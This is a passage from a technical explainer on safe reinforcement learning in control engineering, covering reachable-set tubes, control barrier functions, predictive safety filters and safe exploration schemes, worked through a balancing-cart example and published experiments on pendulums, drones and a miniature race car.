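Along an ellipsoid's axes, the matrix contains the squares of the half-lengths, and the trace is the sum of those squares. The formula is exact for intervals. For example, half-widths of 0.08 and 0.1 give 0.18, the width of the cart's tube after two steps with feedback of −0.4. The formula is less accurate for two thin ellipses at right angles, each with half-lengths of 1 and 0.1. It encloses their sum in a circle of radius 1.42, although the sum extends only 1.1 along either ellipse's axis. A check that uses the circle may reject an input because of states that cannot occur.

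For nonlinear systems, Frauenknecht and colleagues enlarge the ellipsoid further to cover the error from approximating the system as linear. They tested the method on a simulated cart and pole with four states, supplying the error constants the formulas need. The predicted ellipsoids contained the states reached in 100,000 simulated runs.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula h(x) that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller accepts an input only if, for every admitted disturbance,

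h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(x)

where α is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the state never leaves the set. The test predicts only one step, which makes it fast.

For the cart, h = 0.5 − |x| works. With α = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be in the safe set, so it accepts exactly the safe inputs. A smaller α limits how quickly the state may approach the boundary, which can make interventions less abrupt but also rejects some safe inputs. With α = 0.5, the highest input the condition accepts at x = 0.4 is −0.13. At x = 0, it accepts only inputs between −0.15 and 0.15, although all inputs from −0.2 to 0.2 are safe.

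The hard part is finding h. Taking h = 1 − |x| from the constraint |x| ≤ 1 fails because from x = 0.95 the next state can reach 1.04 even under full braking, so no input satisfies the condition there. A valid barrier function has to describe a set that the controller can keep the system in, which is the set the designer was trying to find. Tearle and colleagues say that designing one is generally not trivial, and Frauenknecht and colleagues say that it becomes harder as the number of states grows.

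### Leaving the set implicit

A predictive controller can test an input without describing the safe set explicitly. It solves an optimisation problem to find a plan of N steps that begins with this input, satisfies the constraints under all possible disturbances, and ends in a terminal set. If the problem has a solution, the input is safe. Tearle and colleagues call this an implicit representation of the safe set. For a drone with twelve states and four inputs, a single ten-step trajectory consists of 160 numbers, compared with 2.4 × 10²⁰ grid cells. But the solution applies only to the current state, so the controller has to solve the problem again at the next step.

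A plan of limited length cannot certify every safe state. Suppose the cart's terminal set is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, which the rule u = −0.7x keeps invariant. With a one-step plan, full braking must bring the state into this interval, so 1.2x − 0.1 ≤ 0.2 and therefore x ≤ 0.25. With a two-step plan, the state only has to reach 0.25 after the first step, so x can be as high as 0.292. Each extra step closes a sixth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so a plan of N steps certifies the states up to

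0.5 − 0.3/1.2ᴺ

The table compares this with a check that requires |x| ≤ 1 at each of the N steps but has no terminal set. The true limit is 0.5.

| Steps N | Highest state certified with the terminal set | Highest state accepted without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

With the terminal set, a short horizon makes the controller too cautious, whereas without one it makes the controller unsafe.

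The horizon also affects which inputs pass the check. At x = 0.4, plans of six steps or fewer certify no input, not even the known safe policy's −0.16. Ten-step plans certify inputs from −0.2 to −0.138, about half of the safe range. Twenty-step plans raise the upper limit to −0.089, close to the true limit of −0.08.

Enlarging the terminal set has a similar effect to lengthening the horizon. Extending the set's limit from 0.2 to 0.286, the end of the interval on which u = −0.7x is safe, gains about as much as adding two steps to the horizon.

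Tearle and colleagues took this approach with a miniature remote-controlled racing car because memory and processing power limited the length of their plans. The simplest terminal condition would have required every plan to end with the car driving steadily along the centre line, but that would have made the controller too cautious. Instead, they approximated the car's dynamics by linear equations around steady driving, for a range of road curvatures. They designed one linear control rule and an ellipsoid of states around each steady state, and checked that the rule also kept the full nonlinear model inside the ellipsoid.

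### Scenario trees and a shortcut that fails

To account for disturbances, a scenario tree has one branch for each extreme disturbance at the first step, and each branch splits again at every later step. The plan can use different inputs on different branches, but branches with the same history must share an input because the controller cannot predict which disturbance comes next.

For a linear system with convex constraints (sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points), it is enough to plan for the extreme disturbances. Any other disturbance is a weighted average of the extremes, and applying the same weighted average to the inputs planned for the extremes keeps the system within its constraints. The full tree therefore certifies every input that any causal N-step plan with the same terminal set could certify.

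The problem is that the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. The cart has two extreme draughts, −0.1 and 0.1, so ten steps give 1,024 branches. With four extreme disturbances, the same ten steps would give 1,048,576.

Gros and Zanon proposed a shortcut in their 2019 preprint. They fix a linear feedback in advance and follow only one trajectory for each extreme disturbance, holding that disturbance constant throughout. They claim, by "simple induction", that the convex hull of these trajectories (the smallest convex set that contains them) includes every state the system could reach.

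This claim is not always true. For example, the feedback might multiply the deviation from the planned trajectory by −0.5 at each step, and a disturbance might then shift it by at most 1 in either direction.

| Disturbances | Deviation after one step | Deviation after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1, then −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1, then 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 1, then −1 | 1 | −1.5 |

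The shortcut follows only the constant disturbances in the first two rows, so its convex hull after two steps runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Alternating disturbances produce a deviation of 1.5. Over a long horizon, the deviation tends to 0.67 under constant disturbances and to 2 under alternating ones.

The induction fails because the shortcut combines each extreme deviation only with the disturbance that caused it. Finding the next reachable set requires combining every extreme deviation with every extreme disturbance. The missing combinations don't affect the result for the feedback rules used for the cart so far, which multiply deviations by 0.8 or 0.5. When the factor is positive, the worst case is repeated pushes in the same direction, which the shortcut includes.

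The factor is negative when the feedback overcorrects. For example, feedback of −1.7 would multiply the cart's deviations by 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5. After two steps, the shortcut would predict a deviation of at most 0.05, but alternating draughts could cause one of 0.15. Correcting that would take a push of 0.255, and the motor can supply only 0.2. The shortcut could therefore allow a plan that the motor cannot carry out.

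Rotation can cause the same error. In a simulated example by Gros and colleagues, the state turns by 20 degrees at each step. Without feedback, the effects of a constant disturbance would cancel after 18 steps, when the state has made a full turn. But if the disturbance turned with the state, its effects would add up to 18 times the one-step effect.

The 2020 paper containing this example represents the possible disturbances with a ball rather than a few extreme points. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) doesn't use the shortcut in its definition of safety, which follows the whole set of possible states from step to step. Gros and Zanon's definition of a safe input is also unaffected, since the error is only in using the shortcut to compute the reachable sets.

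The correct calculation takes hardly any more computation. With linear feedback, the largest deviation in any direction is the sum of the largest contributions from the individual steps. In the example above, the latest disturbance contributes at most 1 and the one before it at most 0.5, so the largest deviation is 1.5. With four extreme disturbances and ten steps, this takes 40 evaluations for each linear constraint. The designer can do them all in advance because the feedback is fixed.

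### Tubes with fixed feedback

These sums give the width of a tube. The controller then plans only the central trajectory, leaving enough room around it for the tube. This planning problem is about as large as one without disturbances, but the plan is less flexible than a scenario tree because it always corrects deviations by the same rule.

For the cart, the loss depends on the rule. With the terminal set from −0.2 to 0.2, the highest states that each method certifies are:

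| Steps | Scenario tree | Tube, feedback −0.7 | Tube, feedback −0.4 | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.292 | none |
| 3 | 0.326 | 0.326 | none | none |
| 10 | 0.452 | 0.452 | none | none |

Feedback of −0.7 does as well as the tree, because if the draught pushes outward at every step, the planned input and the correction can add up to full braking, which is also the tree's best response. With feedback of −0.4, the tube's half-width reaches 0.244 after three steps and no longer fits in the terminal set. In systems with several states, even a well-chosen feedback rule usually does worse than the tree, because the best response differs with the direction of the disturbance.

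At x = 0.4, the known safe policy applies an input of −0.16. All the methods below that certify at least one input certify −0.2, but they differ in how much upward exploration they allow.

| Method | Highest input certified at x = 0.4 | Upward exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set | −0.080 | 0.080 |
| Grid of 50 cells | −0.100 | 0.060 |
| Barrier function with α = 0.5 | −0.130 | 0.030 |
| Ten-step tree, or tube with −0.7 | −0.138 | 0.022 |
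| Five-step tree, or tube with −0.7 | none | none |

The grid works well here because the cart has only one state. For a drone, the grid would be too large to store, so the tube would be more realistic.

### Measured solve times

Frauenknecht and colleagues timed the implicit approach on three simulated systems. Their program predicted motion with neural networks and checked each input by solving an optimisation problem. For these tests they simplified the tube calculation and omitted the feedback, so the formal guarantee no longer applied.

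| System | States | Steps planned | Solve time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 15 | 0.27 to 1.68 |
| Drone | 12 | 9 | 10.0 to 25.8 |

From the pendulum to the drone, the shortest solve time grew about 250-fold, to ten seconds, while the number of cells in a 50-point grid would have grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that the method could issue up to 25 commands per second for the pendulum but was not yet fast enough to control the drone in real time.

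An earlier neural-network method, run for comparison, took between 4.7 and 37.2 seconds on the drone. The two programs used different solvers, so the times are weak evidence of which method is inherently faster.

Neural networks make the optimisation problem nonconvex, so a solver can fail to find a plan that exists, and the controller then rejects a safe input. In tests by Frauenknecht and colleagues, the solver found no solution at 0.04 percent of the training steps for the pendulum, 0.75 percent for the cart and pole, and 0.42 percent for the drone. With a linear model and linear constraints, the problem is convex, and a solver can reliably find a solution if there is one.

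### Balls of safe inputs

Certifying many inputs at once reduces the number of checks. In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017), Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues compute a ball of inputs from which a learner can choose freely for a whole run. They developed the method for cooling Google's data centres, where air temperatures must stay below a limit. Running the fans and water flow at high settings is expensive but safe, so the method can use those settings as its initial nominal action.

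The method assumes a linear system with unknown coefficients and estimates them from data, with a bound on the error. It then checks whether a ball of radius δ around the nominal action is safe. An optimisation searches for the worst combination of a model within the error bound and a sequence of inputs within the ball. It optimises one part at a time, holding the others fixed. If the worst predicted state stays within the limit, the method doubles δ and repeats the check. After the first failure, it narrows down the largest radius that passes.

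The method also assumes that, under a constant input, the system's expected state settles to a steady value. This assumption is reasonable for a cooling system but rules out the balancing cart, since no constant push keeps an unstable pole upright.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a ball is safe, because the search finds only a lower bound on the worst case and may miss a worse combination. Lu and colleagues also derived an upper bound, which would rule this out, but it was generally too loose to be useful. In the experiments, they tested only the expected state, without a margin for random noise, so an individual run could still exceed the limit.

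The simulation modeled a single cooling unit with five state variables and two inputs, fan speed and water flow. Each run lasted 20 steps of 30 seconds. One experiment varied the model's error bound and recorded the largest ball of inputs around the nominal action that passed the safety check. The radius was 0.24 at a relative error of 2.15 percent, and at larger errors only the nominal action passed. The radius shrank fastest when the error was small, so even a slightly inaccurate model made the method reject many inputs.

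A second experiment compared exploration in one ball with exploration in up to 14. A ball can grow only until it reaches the nearest unsafe input, even if there are more safe inputs in other directions. For the cart at x = 0.4, a ball around the known safe policy's input of −0.16 can have a radius of at most 0.04 because the motor's limit is −0.2. It covers inputs from −0.2 to −0.12 and misses the safe inputs from −0.12 to −0.08. A second ball of the same radius, centred on −0.12, covers the rest.

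Lu and colleagues centred new balls on random points on the surfaces of existing ones and kept those with a radius above 0.2. After every 100 runs, or 2,000 examples, they updated the model and recomputed the balls. The model errors after 20,000 examples were:

| Exploration | Guaranteed error bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| One ball | 0.0305 | 0.0075 |
| Up to 14 balls | 0.0224 | 0.0045 |

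For the same amount of data, the actual error was 40 percent lower with several balls than with one. If the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, as the theory predicts for large samples, a single ball would need almost three times as many examples to reach the same error. The advantage of using several balls shrank as the amount of data grew. A single cooling unit would take almost seven days to collect 20,000 examples, but a data centre has many units that could explore at the same time.

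## Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter replaces a proposed input that fails the check, because the learner has to apply some input at every step. The filter picks the input closest to the proposal among those that begin a safe plan, so it leaves a safe proposal unchanged.

Wabersich and Zeilinger treat the machine and the filter together as a new system without constraints, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it unmodified. Finding a filter is generally easier than finding a good controller, because the filter only has to keep the system safe while the learner handles the task. The proposed actions can also come from a person, such as a student driver whose mistakes the filter corrects.

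### The planning problem

At each step, the filter plans N inputs, starting with u₀. If the learner proposes the input uₚ, the filter minimises the distance

‖uₚ − u₀‖

subject to four conditions:

1. The planned states start at the measured state and follow the model.
2. Every planned state and input satisfies the constraints.
3. Every planned combination of state and input lies in a region where the designer trusts the model.
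4. The last planned state lies in the terminal set.

Ordinary model predictive control scores the whole plan, but a predictive safety filter scores only the first input. The rest of the plan is a backup and doesn't have to help with the task. For example, a landing drone's backup plan can be to abandon the landing and climb.

The third condition matters when the model is learned from data. Such a model can be badly wrong in states the system has never visited, and a backup plan that passes through those states might not work.

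### What happens when planning fails

The terminal set has to be safe but need not be invariant. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum experiment, it contains the states within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, at speeds of up to 30 degrees per second, and the terminal rule is to switch the motor off. A pendulum at 30 degrees moving outward at 30 degrees per second swings to about 31 degrees, which is outside the terminal set but well within the experiment's limits of −90 and 190 degrees.

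With such a set, the planning problem can have a solution at one step and none at the next. The algorithm therefore has three branches:

1. It tries to plan N steps ahead. If it finds a plan, it applies the first input.
2. If it finds none, it plans over the part of the last full-length plan's horizon that remains.
3. Once that horizon has run out, the state is in the terminal set, and the algorithm applies the terminal rule.

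Suppose the horizon N is 10 steps and the algorithm last found a full-length plan at step 40. It plans nine steps ahead at step 41, and the plan shortens to one step by step 49. From step 50 it applies the terminal rule. At every step it first tries the full horizon again, and it returns to normal operation as soon as that succeeds.

The second branch still minimises the distance to the learner's proposal, so the learner keeps some influence. In the earlier, linear version by Wabersich and Zeilinger, the learner has no influence while the filter replays its stored plan. However, a stored plan is always available, whereas the second branch relies on the solver to find a shorter plan. The proof shows that such a plan exists, but with a nonlinear model the solver could fail to find it.

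### One call for the cart

The linear version suits the cart, because it uses a tube with fixed feedback. The applied input is again a planned input v₀ plus a correction with feedback K:

u = v₀ + K(x − z₀)

The optimisation chooses the central trajectory's first state z₀, which may lie anywhere within the tube's width of the measured state x.

With K = −0.7 and a tube extending 0.2 to either side of the central trajectory, corrections can use up to 0.14 of the motor's strength, which leaves 0.06 for the plan. The terminal set is still the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, so the tube fits inside it only if the central trajectory ends at zero.

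Suppose the cart is at x = 0.4, N is 10, and the learner proposes +0.1. The optimisation starts the central trajectory at 0.2, as far from 0.4 as the tube permits, with a planned input of about 0.002. The applied input is then

0.002 − 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.138

The central state rises to 0.242, and nine planned inputs of −0.06 bring it back to zero. Any higher first input would leave the state too far from zero to return in time.

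The exact safe set at x = 0.4 allows inputs up to −0.08, so the filter lowers the proposal by 0.238 when 0.18 would have been enough. The extra 0.058 comes from the finite horizon. After the first input, nine steps remain, and a nine-step plan can certify states only up to 0.442, while the true limit is 0.5. If the terminal set were the whole interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the filter would return −0.08 even with a one-step plan.

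Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the linear version on a simulated mass on a spring with a damper. The model's parameters were off by 20 percent. They used 600 measurements to set the size of the tube, which was large enough with probability 0.97 according to their bound. The proposed inputs were a sum of two sine waves, chosen to produce informative data. Without the filter, these inputs would have broken the constraints within the first few steps. The filter changed them only when the next state would otherwise have left the safe set.

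### Unknown parameters

The nonlinear version assumes that the designer knows the form of the equations but not their parameters. Bayesian regression, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with data, gives a probability distribution over the parameters. The filter plans with the average parameters and tightens the constraints to allow for the error. At step i of the plan, it multiplies every limit by 1 − εᵢ, where

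εᵢ = ε(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r)

The designer chooses ε. The factor r, between 0 and 1, describes how much of a deviation would remain after one step of feedback.

For the cart with feedback of −0.4, r is 0.8. With ε = 0.1, the state limit of 1 has shrunk by 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244 after one, two and three steps, which are exactly the half-widths of the tube. But the same ε scales every limit, and the motor limit requires ε = 0.2 because correcting a deviation of 0.1 takes an input of 0.04, a fifth of the motor's strength. The state limit therefore shrinks twice as fast as necessary.

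The filter never applies this feedback itself. It plans again at every step, and the proof only needs a suitable feedback rule to exist.

Wabersich and Zeilinger use an error bound that depends on the state and input, since a single bound would have to cover the worst case. They require each planned step to keep this bound below a chosen tolerance. Suppose the designer of the cart knew the effect of the motor only to within 10 percent. The model error could then reach 0.02 at full strength but only 0.005 for an input of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.01, the filter would plan only inputs up to 0.1. This requirement replaces the fixed trusted region, and the permitted region grows automatically as data reduce the uncertainty.

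Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that a filter keeps the system safe with the chosen probability if it finds a plan at the start, the error bound varies slowly enough across states and inputs, and the tolerance is small enough. They concede that the exact thresholds may be hard to compute, so in practice the designer has to tune ε and the tolerance.

### What the probability refers to

If the designer wants the constraints to hold with at least 95 percent probability, the filter uses a region of parameter values that contains the true ones with 95 percent probability, given the data and the prior. If the true parameters are in this region, the model error stays within its bound at every step and the constraints always hold. The proof does not cover the case where they are outside it.

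The 95 percent therefore covers the whole period of operation, but an engineer could not measure it by running one machine many times. The machine has the same parameters in every run, so one with unfavorable parameters could fail every time.

The figure also depends on the equations having the right form. Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear system has no random disturbances, so no choice of parameters accounts for a gust of wind. *Predictive control barrier functions* mentions extensions that allow for external disturbances if the designer knows their maximum size or distribution.

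To test a finished design, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest drawing parameters and starting states at random from the model's probability distribution, simulating a run for each draw, and counting the safe runs. If 99 percent of 1,656 runs are safe, one can conclude with 99 percent confidence that the probability of safety is at least 95 percent. The number of runs needed is the same for a pendulum and an aircraft. However, each test covers only one learning policy, and a learner keeps changing its policy.

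Wabersich and Zeilinger also suggest accepting a lower probability that the system stays safe while it explores, and raising it for long-term operation. This makes sense for cheap hardware, but not for a machine that must never crash, because it accepts the most risk when the model is least accurate.

### The pendulum and the simulated drone

In the pendulum simulation, a motor had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright without letting it go more than 10 degrees past the top. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly and could hold it still only up to about 72 degrees, so it had to build up a swing. The learner chose two moments to switch the motor, which otherwise ran at full torque, and improved its choice over 120 runs. Without a filter, the learner found a way to swing the pendulum up but violated the limits considerably along the way.

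The filter planned 50 steps, or one second, ahead and aimed for 95 percent safety. It started with only ten data points, all from near the hanging position, and the first runs were cautious. Those runs produced 18,000 data points, which made the model accurate enough for a second set of runs, in which the learner completed a swing-up within the limits.

The safety margins in this experiment were large. Wabersich and Zeilinger set ε to 0.02 and r to almost 1. By the formula above, these values shrink the terminal set from 30 degrees on either side to about 0.4 degrees by the end of a plan, so every backup plan had to end with the pendulum hanging almost motionless.

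In the second simulation, an inner controller handled a drone's motors, so the filter could use a model with 10 states and three inputs instead of the full 12 states and four inputs. The model was fitted to test flights at a safe altitude. The drone had to descend from 3.5 metres to a target at 0.2 metres, 2.5 centimetres above the lowest permitted height, while keeping its vertical speed below 1 metre per second.

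The terminal set was all heights above 1.5 metres, where a simple controller could keep the drone safe. Near the ground, the filter therefore accepted an input only if the drone could still climb to 1.5 metres within the 20 planned steps. With the filter, the drone satisfied the constraints in all 240 learning runs, whereas without it the drone hit the ground in many of them. The learning objective heavily penalised corrections by the filter, and the final policy needed none.

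All 240 runs used the same simulated drone, so together they test only once whether the true parameters lay in the region the filter assumed. The perfect record therefore doesn't show that the filter does better than its 90 percent target.

### The miniature race car

Tearle and colleagues tested their 1:28 scale model racing car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter planned 60 steps ahead at 80 steps per second, a horizon of three quarters of a second. The main constraint was that both front corners of the car stay on the track.

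In one test, a person drove the car with a joystick, first normally and then deliberately badly, failing to turn at corners and swerving towards the wall. The filter left the normal driving almost unchanged. When the driving became dangerous, it corrected the steering and the throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

In another test, a neural network learned to imitate an expert controller. In each round, the network drove the car, the expert labelled each state the car had visited with the input it would have chosen, and the network trained on the enlarged data set before driving again. This method only works if the network drives while it is still bad at driving, because otherwise the data set won't include the states its own mistakes lead to. The filter corrected the network repeatedly in the first round but made almost no major corrections a few rounds later.

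The formal guarantee does not fully cover these tests. Tearle and colleagues' terminal set is invariant only while the curvature of the track stays constant, and they accepted a gap in the proof wherever one curve meets the next. They also softened the track and terminal constraints, so the solver could violate them, with a penalty, when it found no other solution.

### Training a drone with the filter switched on

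In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied the effects of using a filter during training. They changed ordinary training in three ways: the filter corrected every unsafe input, the learner received a penalty proportional to the square of the correction, and each run began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

In the first experiment, a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, was trained to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted space. With ordinary training and no penalties, the drone violated the constraints at 82.8 percent of the training steps. With all three changes, it violated them at 0.22 percent, but each training step took about five times as long (11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3).

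For the hardware test, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies in a more detailed simulation and then flew each five times on a real Crazyflie, with the filter on. The highest possible score was 375.

| Training | Score on the real drone | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 47.7% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 311.7 | 14.3% |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 316.1 | 6.3% |
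| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 305.5 | 2.7% |

The policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty did much worse than the others, because it kept receiving corrections it had never encountered in training. A simple penalty for violations recovered most of the loss, and training with the filter added only 1.4 percent to that score. The filter's clearer benefit was fewer violations during training.

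Those violations show that the filter's guarantee did not hold. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.22 percent in the first simulation to their softening of the constraints. In the hardware test, they also set the error bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations, although the largest error they had measured was 0.1267. A bound of 0.1267 would have made the filter more cautious. All the training took place in simulation, so the flights tested finished policies and did not show whether a real drone could explore safely.

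### Late and jerky corrections

A filter that minimises only the present correction passes proposals unchanged until the last moment and then has to correct sharply. Suppose the learner on the cart always proposes +0.1, the air is calm, and the filter knows the exact safe input set. At x = 0.22, the proposal is safe, so the filter passes it unchanged. The state moves to 0.364, where the highest safe input is −0.037, so the filter has to reverse the motor.

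Draughts make this worse. The cart now hovers around 0.4, and a draught can leave it anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. The highest safe input is 0.04 at one end and −0.2 at the other, so the input can jump by more than half the motor's range from one step to the next, which engineers call chattering. Chattering can also threaten safety, because a model fitted to smooth inputs may be less accurate for rapidly changing ones, and its errors may then exceed the bound.

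Tearle and colleagues added a term to their race car filter's objective that penalizes changes in the input. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, object that such a penalty also makes the filter alter safe inputs whenever they change quickly. This is a serious drawback for exploration because random exploratory inputs change at every step. Tearle and colleagues limited the effect by weighting the penalty much less than the distance to the proposed input.

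Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of the corrections over the next M steps. They predict future proposals by running the learned policy on the model. For the cart at x = 0.22, with M = 2 and equal weights, the filter would apply 0.033 and plan 0.044 for the next step, in place of 0.1 followed by −0.037. The planning constraints stay the same, so the safety proof still holds.

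In a test on a real Crazyflie drone, the controller kept steering the drone towards the edge of the permitted space. The drone oscillated near the edge by an average of 16.3 centimetres from peak to peak with the usual objective, and by 3.6 centimetres with M = 10.

The drawback is that the filter sometimes changes a safe input, as it does for the cart at 0.22. It does so only when it predicts a later correction, which is less intrusive than penalising every change. But the prediction is less useful during exploration, because the random part of a future proposal is unknown. In their later training study, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used M = 1 during training and M = 2 only for evaluation.

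### When no safe plan exists

If an unexpected gust pushes the system out of the set of states with a safe plan, all three branches of the algorithm can fail. The filter computed the old plan assuming that no such gust would occur, so the shorter problem may have no solution either. In that case, the filter has no safe input to apply.

Softening the constraints ensures that the optimization problem always has a solution, but if a single objective penalizes both constraint violations and changes to the proposed input, the filter may allow a small violation to stay closer to the proposal. *Predictive control barrier functions* describes a way to avoid this by solving two problems in turn. The first finds the smallest total violation that any plan can achieve, regardless of the proposal. The second finds the input closest to the proposal that can be followed without exceeding that violation.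 When a safe plan exists, the smallest violation is zero and the result is the same as the original filter's. The first problem depends only on the state, so a computer can solve it while the learner is still choosing its input.

This method always returns an input, but it does not ensure that the system becomes safe again, because the controller might postpone the violation to a later step each time it plans. The paper's main proposal therefore makes the limits stricter at each later step of the plan and penalizes plans that end outside the terminal set. When the controller plans again, each state in the old plan is one step closer and has a looser limit, so the old plan needs less violation. The smallest possible total violation then falls from step to step, and the system converges to the set of states from which a safe plan exists.

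Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the recovery in simulations of a system with two states and of a vehicle. The recovery fails when the motor is too weak to correct the lean. If a gust tips the cart to a lean of 1.05, the lean grows to 1.06 at the next step even in calm air with full braking, and it keeps growing.

A filter can also fail to deliver an input because the solver is too slow. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the solver with a fixed sequence of solver-like calculations and uses reinforcement learning to adjust their parameters without an explicit model of the system. In benchmark tests, each step took far less computation than in a conventional predictive filter. The filter provably stays safe under a certain condition, but that condition does not yet allow for uncertainty in the system, such as the cart's draught.

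## Generating exploration that satisfies the constraints by construction

A predictive safety filter lets the learner propose any input and corrects the unsafe ones. A learner can also avoid unsafe proposals by choosing at random only among inputs that begin a safe plan. Gros and Zanon do this by using a robust MPC problem as the policy, instead of a neural network, and adding the randomness to the problem's objective.

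### An optimisation problem as the policy

Robust MPC plans over a finite horizon, with constraints tight enough to allow for the admitted disturbances, and applies the first input of the plan. For the cart, one step is enough because the formula for the safe inputs is exact. Suppose the controller picks, from the safe inputs, the one that minimises

(1.2x + u)² + 2u²

The first term penalises the predicted lean and the second penalises use of the motor. The minimum is at u = −0.4x, the known safe policy. The learner can adjust the numbers in this objective and the assumed bound on the draught, which determines the constraints. Gros and Zanon collect all such numbers in a vector θ and adjust it with a policy gradient method to lower the expected cost J.

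The constraints alone determine which inputs are safe, and the controller uses its objective to choose among them. Randomly changing the objective therefore changes the input but keeps it within the safe set. This holds only if the constraints are sound, and the constant-disturbance shortcut that Gros and Zanon use to build them can miss some reachable states.

To improve the policy, the learner estimates the gradient of J by averaging the product

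(gradient of log π(u|x) with respect to θ) × δ, with δ = L(x, u) + γV(next state) − V(x)

Here π(u|x) is the probability density with which the policy picks input u in state x, and V is the estimated future cost from a state. If an input costs more than expected, δ is positive and the learner changes θ to make that input less likely. A scheme for safe exploration therefore has to generate random safe inputs and provide a way to compute how their probability density depends on θ. Gros and Zanon compare three such schemes.

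### Resampling until an input passes

The simplest scheme adds random noise to the input the policy chooses, checks the result, and draws new noise if the result is unsafe. At x = 0.4, the cart's policy chooses −0.16, and the safe inputs run from −0.2 to −0.08. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, 44 percent of draws are safe, so the controller needs about 2.3 checks per input on average. The number of checks rises steeply near the edge of the safe state set.

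| State x | Draws accepted | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 0.49 | 4.8% | 21 |
| 0.5 | none | never finishes |

Checking an input for the cart means comparing it with two limits, but in a larger system each check requires solving a planning problem. Draws also pass less often when there are more inputs. If a machine had four independent inputs, each with the cart's 44 percent chance of passing, only 4 percent of draws would pass, and the controller would need 26 checks on average to find one that does.

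The policy gradient is harder to obtain. Resampling divides the normal density by the probability of acceptance, so the gradient also depends on how θ changes that probability. For example, moving the centre of the noise from −0.16 to −0.15 raises the acceptance rate by 0.6 percentage points. The controller would need tens of thousands of checks to detect such a small difference by counting accepted draws.

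Because V is an estimate, leaving this term out would let errors in V distort the gradient. If V were exact, the term would cancel, because it depends on the state but not on the input drawn, and δ would average zero over the inputs in each state.

### Sampling from a softmax over the MPC cost

A softmax policy makes cheap inputs more likely than expensive ones. Gros and Zanon fix the first input at u, let the optimiser find the best plan that begins with it, and make the density of u proportional to

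exp(−cost of that plan)

Inputs with no safe plan have infinite cost and therefore zero probability.

At x = 0.4, dividing the cart's objective by 6 and dropping a constant leaves ½(u + 0.16)², which is minimized by the same input. Using this objective directly in the softmax would make all safe inputs almost equally likely, because the density would vary by only 0.3 percent between them. Multiplying it by 100 would give the same distribution as resampling with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scale of the objective therefore controls how widely the policy explores.

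The gradient takes little computation, because standard results for optimisation problems give the effect of θ on the optimal cost once the solver has found the solution. Gros and Zanon's formula uses only this effect and omits the change in the softmax's normalising constant. Like the acceptance term in resampling, this change cancels only if V is exact.

Drawing an input takes the most computation. The usual method is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts from some input, proposes a random change, and accepts or rejects the change based on the ratio of the densities at the new and current inputs. The accepted inputs follow the desired distribution only after many steps, and each step requires solving another planning problem.

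### Adding a random term to the cost

Gros and Zanon prefer to draw a random number d, or one number per input if there are several, and add d·u₀ to the objective, where u₀ is the first planned input. The controller solves this disturbed problem once and applies the result. For the cart at x = 0.4, it minimises

½(u + 0.16)² + d·u

Without limits, the solution would be −0.16 − d, so a positive d pushes the input down and a negative d pushes it up. The original objective has six times the curvature, so the same d would move the input only a sixth as far. The designer must therefore match the spread of d to the curvature of the cost. In a system with several inputs, the controller explores most in directions where the cost is flattest.

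*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* uses the same idea with Q-learning and describes a variant that penalises the distance between the first input and a random target. In both versions, the controller satisfies every constraint of the planning problem while it explores.

| Scheme | Optimisations per applied input | What the policy gradient requires |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | One per draw: 2.3 on average for the cart at 0.4 | The effect of θ on the acceptance probability, estimated by sampling |
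| Softmax | One per Metropolis–Hastings step, usually many | The effect of θ on the optimal cost |
| Random term d·u₀ | One | First and second derivatives of the optimal plan |

For the random term, the learner finds the derivatives by solving sets of linear equations, without further sampling. The second derivatives take a lot of computation when θ has many parameters, because each parameter adds its own equations.

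With the cart's simple objective, this scheme applies exactly the input that a safety filter would return for the proposal −0.16 − d. Its advantage is that the learner can calculate the probability density of the input the machine receives, whereas an unmodified learner behind a filter can calculate only the density of its own proposal. However, this density does not exist at the limits of the safe set, so the learner cannot calculate it there.

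### Why probability piles up on the boundary

Suppose x = 0.4 and d has a standard deviation of 0.1. In 34 percent of draws, d is above 0.04, so the unrestricted solution is below −0.2 and the controller applies −0.2. In another 21 percent, d is below −0.08 and the controller applies −0.08. In the remaining 44 percent, it applies an input between these two values.

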